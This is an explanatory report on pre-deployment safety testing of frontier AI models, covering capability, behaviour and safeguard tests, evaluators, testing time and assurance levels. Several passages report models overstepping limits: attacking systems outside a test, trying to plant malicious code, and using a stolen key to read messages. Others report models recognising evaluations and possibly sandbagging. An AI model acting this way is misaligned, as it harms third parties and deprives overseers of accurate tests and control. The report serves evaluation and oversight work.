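# Pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models: basic and extensive testing, and what is disclosed

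## What testing before release is and who does it

Pre-deployment testing is the safety testing that an AI developer does, or lets others do, before it releases a model to customers or the public. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was tested extensively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts told Astra to find a way to break into a widely used web browser. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release. OpenAI also took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace, and checked the results with a monitor. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One part of the company's automated attempts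 to break Astra's protections against misuse took an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. Outside organisations also tested the model, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan.

Astra is a frontier model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for the most capable foundation models, which are general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build. The models that qualify change quickly. The report's examples from March 2025 included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, which newer models have since far surpassed.

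A model changes throughout training, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The checkpoint that testers receive may differ from the one that customers get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol. The results in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* come from one that "was stated to be" the representative launch candidate, which suggests that SecureBio relied on what it was told. Developers sometimes test unfinished checkpoints on purpose. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 had refused or deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capability, Anthropic sampled transcripts from two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one, according to the blogger thezvi's account of the model's documentation in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

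Developers usually report their testing in a system card, a document published with the model. They can give little detail about how they reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Much of what the public knows about Astra's tests comes from OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a good result.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. These levels are called thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown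 flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers help it perform as well as it can. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do, for instance whether it lies, cheats or goes beyond its instructions. A safeguard test measures how well protections such as trained refusals, filters and restricted access prevent people from misusing the model's dangerous abilities.

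Astra's hacking tests show how similar tasks can measure either capability or behaviour. ExploitGym measures capability with 869 challenges, in each of which the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model proves success by retrieving a "flag", a hidden string that it can reach only by breaking in. To test behaviour, OpenAI took a selection of the hardest problems and planted a second flag in the systems surrounding the test, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

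OpenAI tested the safeguards with a similar benchmark, ExploitBench. Its testers used jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, to check whether Astra would produce working attacks with its protections switched on. The jailbreaks OpenAI already knew about no longer produced any attacks that counted as working. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help write attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures against them.

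The three kinds of test also require the model to be in different states. SecureBio measured Astra's biological capabilities with the production filters off, and for some tests it used a helpful-only version, whose refusals had been removed or reduced. OpenAI ran the planted-flag test without cyber safeguards to see how the model itself tended to behave. Safeguard tests have to be run with the protections on.

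Mistaking a safeguard for a lack of knowledge can lead to a badly wrong reading of a test. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. Astra answered 63.33% correctly, well below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. A refusal is the safeguard working, and the model may still have known the answer. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That figure is deliberately an upper bound, so Astra's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, and OpenAI treated the model as above the baseline.

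A developer's response depends on what the tests find. NPR reported that a developer that finds a model very capable in hacking or biology might train it to decline certain requests from the general public, while one that finds it lying or doing things nobody assigned might disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. Behaviour tests are probably the hardest of the three to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

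### Who does the testing

Most testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described in November 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have in-house programmes, whose teams can see more than any outside tester. When OpenAI's in-house testers attacked Astra, for example, they could read its chain of thought (the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers or acts) and the confidential policies behind its safeguards, so they could tell why an attack had failed and adjust the next one. These testers also work for a company that earns money when the model ships, which is a reason to want other testers as well, but hardly a reason to discount the in-house results. Some of those results are unflattering. OpenAI itself reported that Astra's reasoning was harder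 to monitor than its predecessor's.

Private firms do some of the testing for developers. Irregular, a security firm, tested Astra on 226 hacking challenges built on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses) received a special connection that showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which ordinary customers can't see. The organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's own criteria for severity.

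Red-teaming contractors have an interest in being hired again. OpenAI does return to the same firms launch after launch, with some justification, since they get to know its systems and refine their attacks. When Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of model safety in December, it said that it funds the public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control over them, "unlike its private evaluations conducted for AI labs". It did not describe the terms of the private work, but the natural inference is that the client pays and has some say over what is published.

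Independent nonprofits try to avoid that dependence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which is best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete, is funded by donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies. But it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free, which it says, in a disclosure quoted by NPR, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". SecureBio follows its own published principles and practices, which build on AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which evaluators disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Such rules bind the evaluator but give it no power over the developer, including over how long it can test a model; SecureBio had four business days with Astra.

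Government institutes also test models, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. They have no products or clients, and AISI's work on Astra shows why that independence is useful. AISI built a simulation in which the model faced a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software that other people rely on. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's own planted-flag test, which probed a closely related weakness, had recorded no attacks. The two results don't contradict each other, because the settings differed. Astra also often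 considered in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be a simulation, so its behavior there may not carry over to real systems. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a more favorable impression of the model.

An institute lacks authority over developers. In April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration before the model's release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety, and that such testing is of limited use while companies have no obligation to heed it. The second conclusion seems slightly too strong, since AISI's finding did prompt a repair, but the first is hard to dispute.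 No law compels developers to admit outside testers of any kind, so all of them work by the developer's permission. In September 2026, however, Anthropic went further than before and announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company.

### How the practice began

Much of this testing is modeled on a small experiment from 2023. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, a risk that OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* called speculative. The versions ARC tested were ineffective at this, but that result has no bearing on what current models can do.

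The caveats are less out of date. OpenAI wrote at the time that, to judge the model reliably, ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, which is further training for the task being tested. Three years later, Apollo Research was still testing a "near-final" version of Astra, and for only three days. There has been some progress on fine-tuning, because a helpful-only version, such as the one SecureBio received, lacks the refusals that an evaluator might otherwise want to train out. It does not replace training for a specific task.

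When ARC ran its tests, OpenAI had no published framework for what it would do if the model succeeded. It published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). From then on, a test result could trigger a commitment to add safeguards or hold a model back, though OpenAI had written the commitment itself and could rewrite it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was doing so. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the decision came after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber testing.

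### Which deployment?

"Before deployment" can refer to more than one point in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which the model runs in isolated computing environments; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which people and organisations outside the company get access to it. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A test done before public release can therefore come after employees have been using the model for some time.

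The order matters because a model can do damage while in internal use. An AI assistant used by employees may have access to a company's code and credentials, and sometimes to its monitoring systems. In one simulated task drawn from OpenAI's internal coding work, the user wanted to know why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without clear authorisation.

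Developers have varied in how much testing they complete before broad internal use. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside tests had preceded broad internal deployment. One answered that the tests were completed afterwards, and another that only those for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had all come first (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before employees generally could use the model as a coding agent, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

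Even a check before internal use can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while undergoing a test. Problems from ExploitGym were central to the incident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written before the attack, argues that periodic assessments of a whole company, including its internal models, look much more promising for judging the risk of misaligned AI than the usual assessment of one model at its public launch. The July incident seems to strengthen that argument, at least for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Most of the exposure to misuse by outsiders still begins at public launch.

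Public release is a matter of degree. OpenAI deployed Astra broadly but planned to widen access to its advanced cyber defence abilities in phases, through a programme called Daybreak that began with a limited set of organisations. When the system card for GPT-5.6 appeared in June 2026, only users approved by the White House could try the model, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool, according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*.

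How widely a developer releases a model affects which of its tests matter most. AISI found GPT-5.5 roughly as able as Mythos, if slightly worse, at carrying out a cyberattack. Much of the protection for Mythos came from choosing which customers could use it, whereas OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to prevent users from accessing its dangerous abilities. AISI had been unable to test those safeguards in their final form.

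## What separates extensive testing from basic testing

No official line separates basic testing from extensive testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found no set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that was both universally accepted and detailed enough to use. A single label would also mislead, because testing can be extensive in one respect and basic in another. For example, OpenAI checked Astra's behaviour on tens of thousands of coding tasks, while Apollo Research had only three days with the model.

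It makes more sense to judge each dimension of testing depth separately. The table describes the two ends of nine dimensions, and most real testing falls between them. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability.

| Dimension | Basic | Extensive | Cost of the extensive choice | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | One or two familiar risks, often with public question sets | Every risk in the developer's safety framework, plus behaviour and safeguards | Specialists in each field; private tests | Clearing a model that is dangerous in a field nobody examined |
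| Version tested | One checkpoint with its protections on | The launch candidate, a helpful-only version and several checkpoints | Building a dangerous extra version and guarding it | Mistaking refusal for inability; testing a model that customers never get |
| Elicitation | One standard prompt | Prompts adapted to the model, repeated attempts to fix what went wrong, sometimes further training | Skilled engineers' time, again for each model | Mistaking weak testing for a weak model |
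| Tools and computing budget | A chat window and short answers | A command line, specialist software, and hours or days of work per task | Computing; secure test environments | Missing abilities that appear only in long tasks |
| Number of runs | One per task | Ten or more per task | Computing and grading, which grow with every run | Missing a rare success, or mistaking luck for skill |
| Comparison with human experts | None, or an old pass mark | Experts attempt the same tasks | Recruiting and paying scarce people | Misjudging what a score means in practice |
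| Calendar time | A few days | Several weeks, with room to follow up surprises | A later launch | Publishing a first result that nobody has checked |
| Outside involvement | None, or comments on the developer's own results | Outsiders choose their methods and publish their findings | Staff support; sharing secrets | Leaving the developer's blind spots and conflicts of interest unchallenged |
| Power over release | Results go into the system card whatever they are | A written rule can block the launch | Possible delay or cancellation | Finding a danger and releasing the model regardless |

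Testing three versions of a model ten times each takes 30 times the computing of testing one version once, and giving the model longer to work adds to that. This is one reason developers limit their testing, and why it matters where they cut back. The French National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security has published guidance on testing with limited resources. According to UK AISI, the guidance recommends that evaluators first work out which results would affect a decision.

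SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was uneven in this way. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests at least ten times and compared the scores with those of human specialists. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio found, on fairly solid evidence, that the model scored 52.0% on a test of 322 questions about practical virology, better than any of the experts who had taken it, although experts often answered only part of a test.

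The test's weak point was the version of the model used. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block biological questions, but the model still had its trained refusals. It refused so often on a set of nine protein-design tasks with possible harmful uses that SecureBio found it difficult to conclude much from the remaining answers. The refusals were also hard to score. On one task, the model stated a refusal in every run but still earned marks because it went on to give part of the answer, so counting refusals alone would have overstated how well the safeguard worked.

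### One model tested twice

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network and copy a protected database without human help. If it can, the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. All numbers in this example are invented.

The basic test takes three days. Testers give the launch candidate 40 short hacking exercises in a chat window, leaving its protections on and allowing one attempt at each. The model solves 10, fails 15 and refuses 15. Its score is 25%, well below the 50% pass mark the developer used for its last model. Nobody tries the full break-in, because a model can't carry one out in a chat window. The developer concludes that the model falls short of the threshold.

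The extensive test takes five weeks and begins with a helpful-only version of the model. This version solves 11 of the 15 exercises that the launch candidate refused, which brings the total to 21 out of 40, or 52.5%. The score is now above the pass mark, although the model's ability has not changed.

The testers then give the model a command line and software for keeping notes during a long task, and ask it to carry out the full break-in. It fails five times. The testers read the records of those attempts and find that the model got into the network every time but then ran out of computing budget. They quadruple the budget, and the model copies the database in 3 of the next 20 attempts. Two of four human experts complete the same exercise, each in about 20 hours.

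The basic testers reported their score correctly but mistakenly treated it as a measure of what the model could do. Several dimensions of the testing contributed to that mistake, and fixing only one would not have revealed the full break-in. For instance, with the larger budget but a single attempt, the testers would probably have seen the model fail, because it succeeded only 15% of the time, whereas an attacker can keep trying.

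Customers would not get the helpful-only version, so the extensive result shows only what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The developer still has to test how easily those safeguards fail.

Something similar happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for dangerous sequences, and in one of its tests SecureBio asks a model to design sequences that get past this screening. The launch candidate refused outright. The helpful-only version reliably found a method that evades one commercial screening program, which earned it the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The method was already known and would be inconvenient to use in practice, so the model had not found a new route to a weapon.

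The same assessment was less thorough on safeguards, which SecureBio tested only after OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations. The model refused 66% of the high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. In its published practices, SecureBio asks developers for access before release to both a version as close as possible to the one they will deploy, with its safeguards, and a version without filters or safety training.

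### How long testing takes

The best-known figures on testing time are from April 2025 and are no longer current. The Financial Times reported that month that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, whereas testers had only days to evaluate o3, then OpenAI's newest model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some had less than a week and quoted a tester at the time as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

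The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that people involved in the work also complained of less thorough tests and insufficient resources. OpenAI had promised specialised tests, which can require custom data and fine-tuning, for misuse such as developing biological weapons. The newspaper reported that the company had run these tests only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing unfinished checkpoints.

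OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. There was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, but OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The contrast between six months and a few days may overstate the decline, because the first figure seems to cover a model's whole testing period and the second covers the time that particular testers had. OpenAI's point about automation is also partly reasonable, since a company with enough computers can run thousands of tests at once. But experts still need time to question the model and read what it did, and testers who find something odd need time to design another test. Automation also doesn't address the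 complaint about fine-tuning, which concerned tests that OpenAI had reportedly not run on its newer models.

Outside testers still appeared to be short of time in 2026. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight calendar days, from 2 to 9 April. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days for Astra, reduced the scope of its work and then received four. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

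OpenAI's own testers had longer with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, although the finding was still unconfirmed. By 1 September OpenAI was describing how it had assessed Astra against the two conditions for the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. The launch came 27 days after the first public warning, several times as long as SecureBio or Apollo had.

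More capable models may need longer tests. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours, so a tester with six calendar days could fit in only three such attempts one after another, with little time to learn from each. Running them in parallel would allow more attempts, but the tester could not use the results of one to adjust the next.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum. A developer would have to wait a fixed number of days before using a new checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and could rise to 90, because problems that involve long tasks, memory or large groups of cooperating models are harder to bring out quickly. A fixed wait would weaken the commercial pressure to finish early. It would not guarantee good use of the time, since a developer could wait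 90 days and run the basic test from the example above.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose grading scrutiny more formally, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how confident an outside auditor can be in its conclusions about a company.

An audit at AAL-1, or limited assurance, typically lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send prompts to several versions of a model, read its chain of thought, switch its filters on and off, and run their own tests for dangerous capabilities. They largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They can detect abilities that standard methods bring out but not those that require sophisticated elicitation, so they could easily miss the network break-in in the example.

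AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditors can remove all of a model's protections, interview staff and examine records of how the company made its decisions. They repeat a sample of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one that customers use. They can find out whether the company was careless or selected favourable results, but they could miss a determined cover-up.

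At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for several years, has full access to the company's models, and may examine any system or decision. AAL-4 adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware. It is meant to catch deliberate deception even by a company with ample resources, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying arms-control treaties.

They acknowledge that their cost estimates are loose. They put AAL-1 at about $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the two highest levels at several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

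The levels cover time, access and independence well. They also cover whether the company follows its own procedures, which the table does not. But each level combines things that can vary separately. No single level describes SecureBio's testing of Astra, for example. SecureBio used a helpful-only version for some tests, which is close to the access that Brundage and colleagues describe at AAL-2, but it had the model for only a few days, less time than a typical AAL-1 audit takes.

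The system also excludes testing by the developer itself, because Brundage and colleagues do not consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance. That is sensible for a measure of trust, but it means that OpenAI's own long effort to break Astra's safeguards would not qualify for any level, while a weak set of questions from an outside auditor could. The levels do not specify a number of runs, require a comparison with human experts or give the auditor a veto over release. At AAL-2, an auditor can confirm that the company followed its own release rule, even if that rule is lenient.

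An assurance level is therefore a better guide to how far an outsider has verified a company's claims than to how hard anyone searched for dangerous abilities, and judging a particular model requires knowing both.

### Lighter testing for updates and weaker models

Developers release many models and change them often, so extensive testing every time would be wasteful. A small model that performs far below existing ones is unlikely to add much danger. Full tests would also occupy scarce specialists. The head of one nonprofit told NPR that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations. If specialists spend a month testing a minor update, they have less time to test the next flagship model. Delay can also be risky, for instance when an update repairs a safeguard that people are already getting around.

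Most proposals accept some version of this argument. Brundage and colleagues think lower assurance is appropriate where a mistaken audit would do less harm. annawang would exempt models below a minimum level of capability and let an auditor approve early use of a checkpoint in an emergency. The industry's position leaves more to the developer. A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, describes internal teams that assess a model's capabilities and then its protections, with outside assessment added "where appropriate".

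Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose a developer repeats its full tests only when a model scores at least 10 points higher than the previous release. Five updates that each add 4 points would raise the score by 20 without triggering the tests. The developer can avoid this by comparing each update with the last fully tested model. The third update would then score 12 points above that model and trigger the tests.

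annawang's proposal works in this way. The waiting period applies once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a developer could not avoid it by moving in small steps. The developer would make the first judgement about whether a model qualified and would face a penalty if it later turned out to be wrong. That judgement depends on testing too. A quick test with poor elicitation could make a strong model look weak enough to escape the thorough one, so even a screening test needs a helpful-only version and reasonable tools.

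Comparing scores also fails when the model stays the same but its surroundings change. A developer might connect the model to a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that such modest-looking changes can materially alter the potential for misuse. A test of the model alone would show no difference. Weaker models can pose a related problem if the company runs them internally with wider permissions than the public product has.

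Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it depends on. The conclusion would be downgraded or flagged for review if any of these changed materially. They concede that AI evaluators, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed thresholds for what counts as material. AI systems also change far more often than most regulated products.

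Until such an agreement exists, a reasonable compromise would be to run inexpensive automated tests after every change and full tests when the changes since the last full round pass a fixed limit. Full tests should also run after a set period, even if the scores have barely changed. Automated retesting is good at showing that an old weakness has returned, as when OpenAI retried known jailbreaks on Astra. It is much worse at finding new abilities, because somebody has to think of the test first.

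## Testing what a model can do

Testers begin a capability test by describing a harm that people fear. They find the step toward that harm where a model would help most and build tasks that represent it. They then draw out the model's full ability, score its work, compare the score with those of people or earlier models, and check the result against a threshold. Mistakes can happen at every stage of testing, and later stages rarely correct them.

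### From a feared harm to a threshold

The claim that AI might help someone make a virus is too vague to test. Testers have to decide who the attacker is, what they want to do, and how far they would get without the model. A model that is no help to a state laboratory may still help a novice. If testers leave out a harm at this stage, nobody builds a test for it. For instance, OpenAI's ExploitGym scores did not indicate that models might attack Hugging Face during a test.

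According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), causing severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and people fail at some steps far more often than at others. A model adds the most danger when it helps with the steps where attackers currently fail. Testers who pick an easier step may find that the model helps a great deal with something attackers could already do.

Testers can't let a model make a dangerous virus or break into a real bank, so they use substitutes such as a harmless virus, a set of questions or a simulated network. A simulated network that nobody defends makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested makes it look safer. AISI ran into such an obstacle in April 2026 when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The model failed, but AISI's *Our evaluation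 of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The failure therefore showed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

In practice, elicitation is mostly debugging. Testers ideally use a helpful-only version of the model. They write a prompt and give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, keep notes and work for hours. Then they run the tasks and read the records of the failures. Some failures reflect the model's limits, but others come from a broken tool, an ambiguous instruction or a budget that ran out. The testers fix those problems and run the task again. They stop when the remaining failures seem to reflect the model's limits, or when they run out of time.

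The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model is allowed to use can change its test results. In one of its test suites, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit and AISI's simple scaffold understate what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

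A reader can sometimes check whether the budget was large enough. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves of performance against reasoning effort instead of single scores. If such a curve flattens out, more effort would probably add little. If it is still rising at the highest effort tested, the test did not reach the model's limit.

A model may also hold back deliberately, particularly if it recognises a test. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, Astra, on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worried about this, though more because of a general concern about deliberate underperformance than because of these scores. Testers can't tell from a lower score alone whether a model has become weaker or is hiding what it can do, so they have to look for other evidence, such as its chain of thought.

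Scoring is easiest when a task has an answer that a program can check, like a hidden flag. The program can mark thousands of runs, but it records only whether the model returned the flag, so someone still has to read a sample of the runs to find out whether the model broke in as intended or found a shortcut. Open-ended work needs human graders, who are slower and may disagree.

The score then needs a comparison. Human experts are the most informative comparison and the hardest to get. AISI timed people on a little over a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. Earlier models are easier to compare with, but their scores can also change. OpenAI warns that the figures for older models in the GPT-5.6 card come from recent versions of those models and may differ from what it published at their launch. Comparing scores from old and new system cards can therefore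 misrepresent progress.

Thresholds describe events in the world, so someone has to decide which test scores would count as reaching them. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical in cybersecurity because its two larger models found vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target on their own. This is a fair reading of a threshold that concerns complete attacks, but it relies on the models' failures, which are harder to interpret than successes.

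### Biology: question sets and a laboratory trial

Developers rely heavily on question sets in biology because they are quick, cheap and safe. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on many of them. But question sets measure what a model knows, and the feared harm also depends on whether a person can do practical laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had at most ten participants. The researchers assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off.

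The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, across 39 four-hour sessions. Their five goals were to handle tiny volumes of liquid accurately, grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received no instructions for these tasks, so they had to work out a method and pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group each participant belonged to.

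Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was larger and significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but this is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone because it leaves out people who attended fewer.

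Only nine people finished the sequence, so the main comparison is too imprecise to show that the models were useless. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. With the kind of one-sided test the researchers used, a trial would need more than 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6%.

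More detailed measurements suggested some benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. After the trial, they also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For these people and these models, a modest benefit is most likely, and a tenfold increase is very hard to reconcile with the data.

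The participants' chat records help explain why models with expert-level scores did not give expert-level help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single model, and participants with access to models became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

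So a question set can overstate the danger, while weak elicitation leads testers to understate it. It is unknown how much question sets overstate the danger in 2026. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have far surpassed, and their participants may have asked poor questions. People with more laboratory experience, or more practice with the models, might have got more from the same systems.

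A trial like this also takes too long to fit between the end of a model's training and its launch. The laboratory work took eight weeks, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Developers can use such trials to learn how to interpret a given score on a question set, but they will usually apply what they learn to a later model than the one in the trial.

### Cyber: a simulated company network

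Hacking is easier to test realistically, because a simulated computer network can behave much like a real one. But many tests isolate one skill, as AISI's capture-the-flag exercises do. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

A real attacker has to combine many such skills. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from the first scouting to a full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens for each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

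Counting completed steps helps distinguish between models that never finish the task. But it treats all steps as equal, and a single hard step can stop every attempt at the same place.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a reader who knew only the model's name could not tell which result applied.

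These results support only the conclusion that Mythos Preview can attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. However, performance was still improving when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Nobody has measured whether the lack of defenders raised the model's performance more than the token limit lowered it.

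### What ten runs can show

Ten attempts at a 20-hour attack use a lot of computing power but are still a small sample. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. With 6 successes, it runs from about 26% to 88%.

The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in 10 runs could easily be luck. If the two checkpoints were equally capable and produced nine successes between them in 20 runs, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60% takes roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint is probably better, since AISI reported stronger cyber results for it overall and it finished Cooling Tower, but the two scores on The Last Ones are not enough to show that. The matching scores of 3 in 10 also do not show that GPT-5.5 and the older checkpoint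 were equally good.

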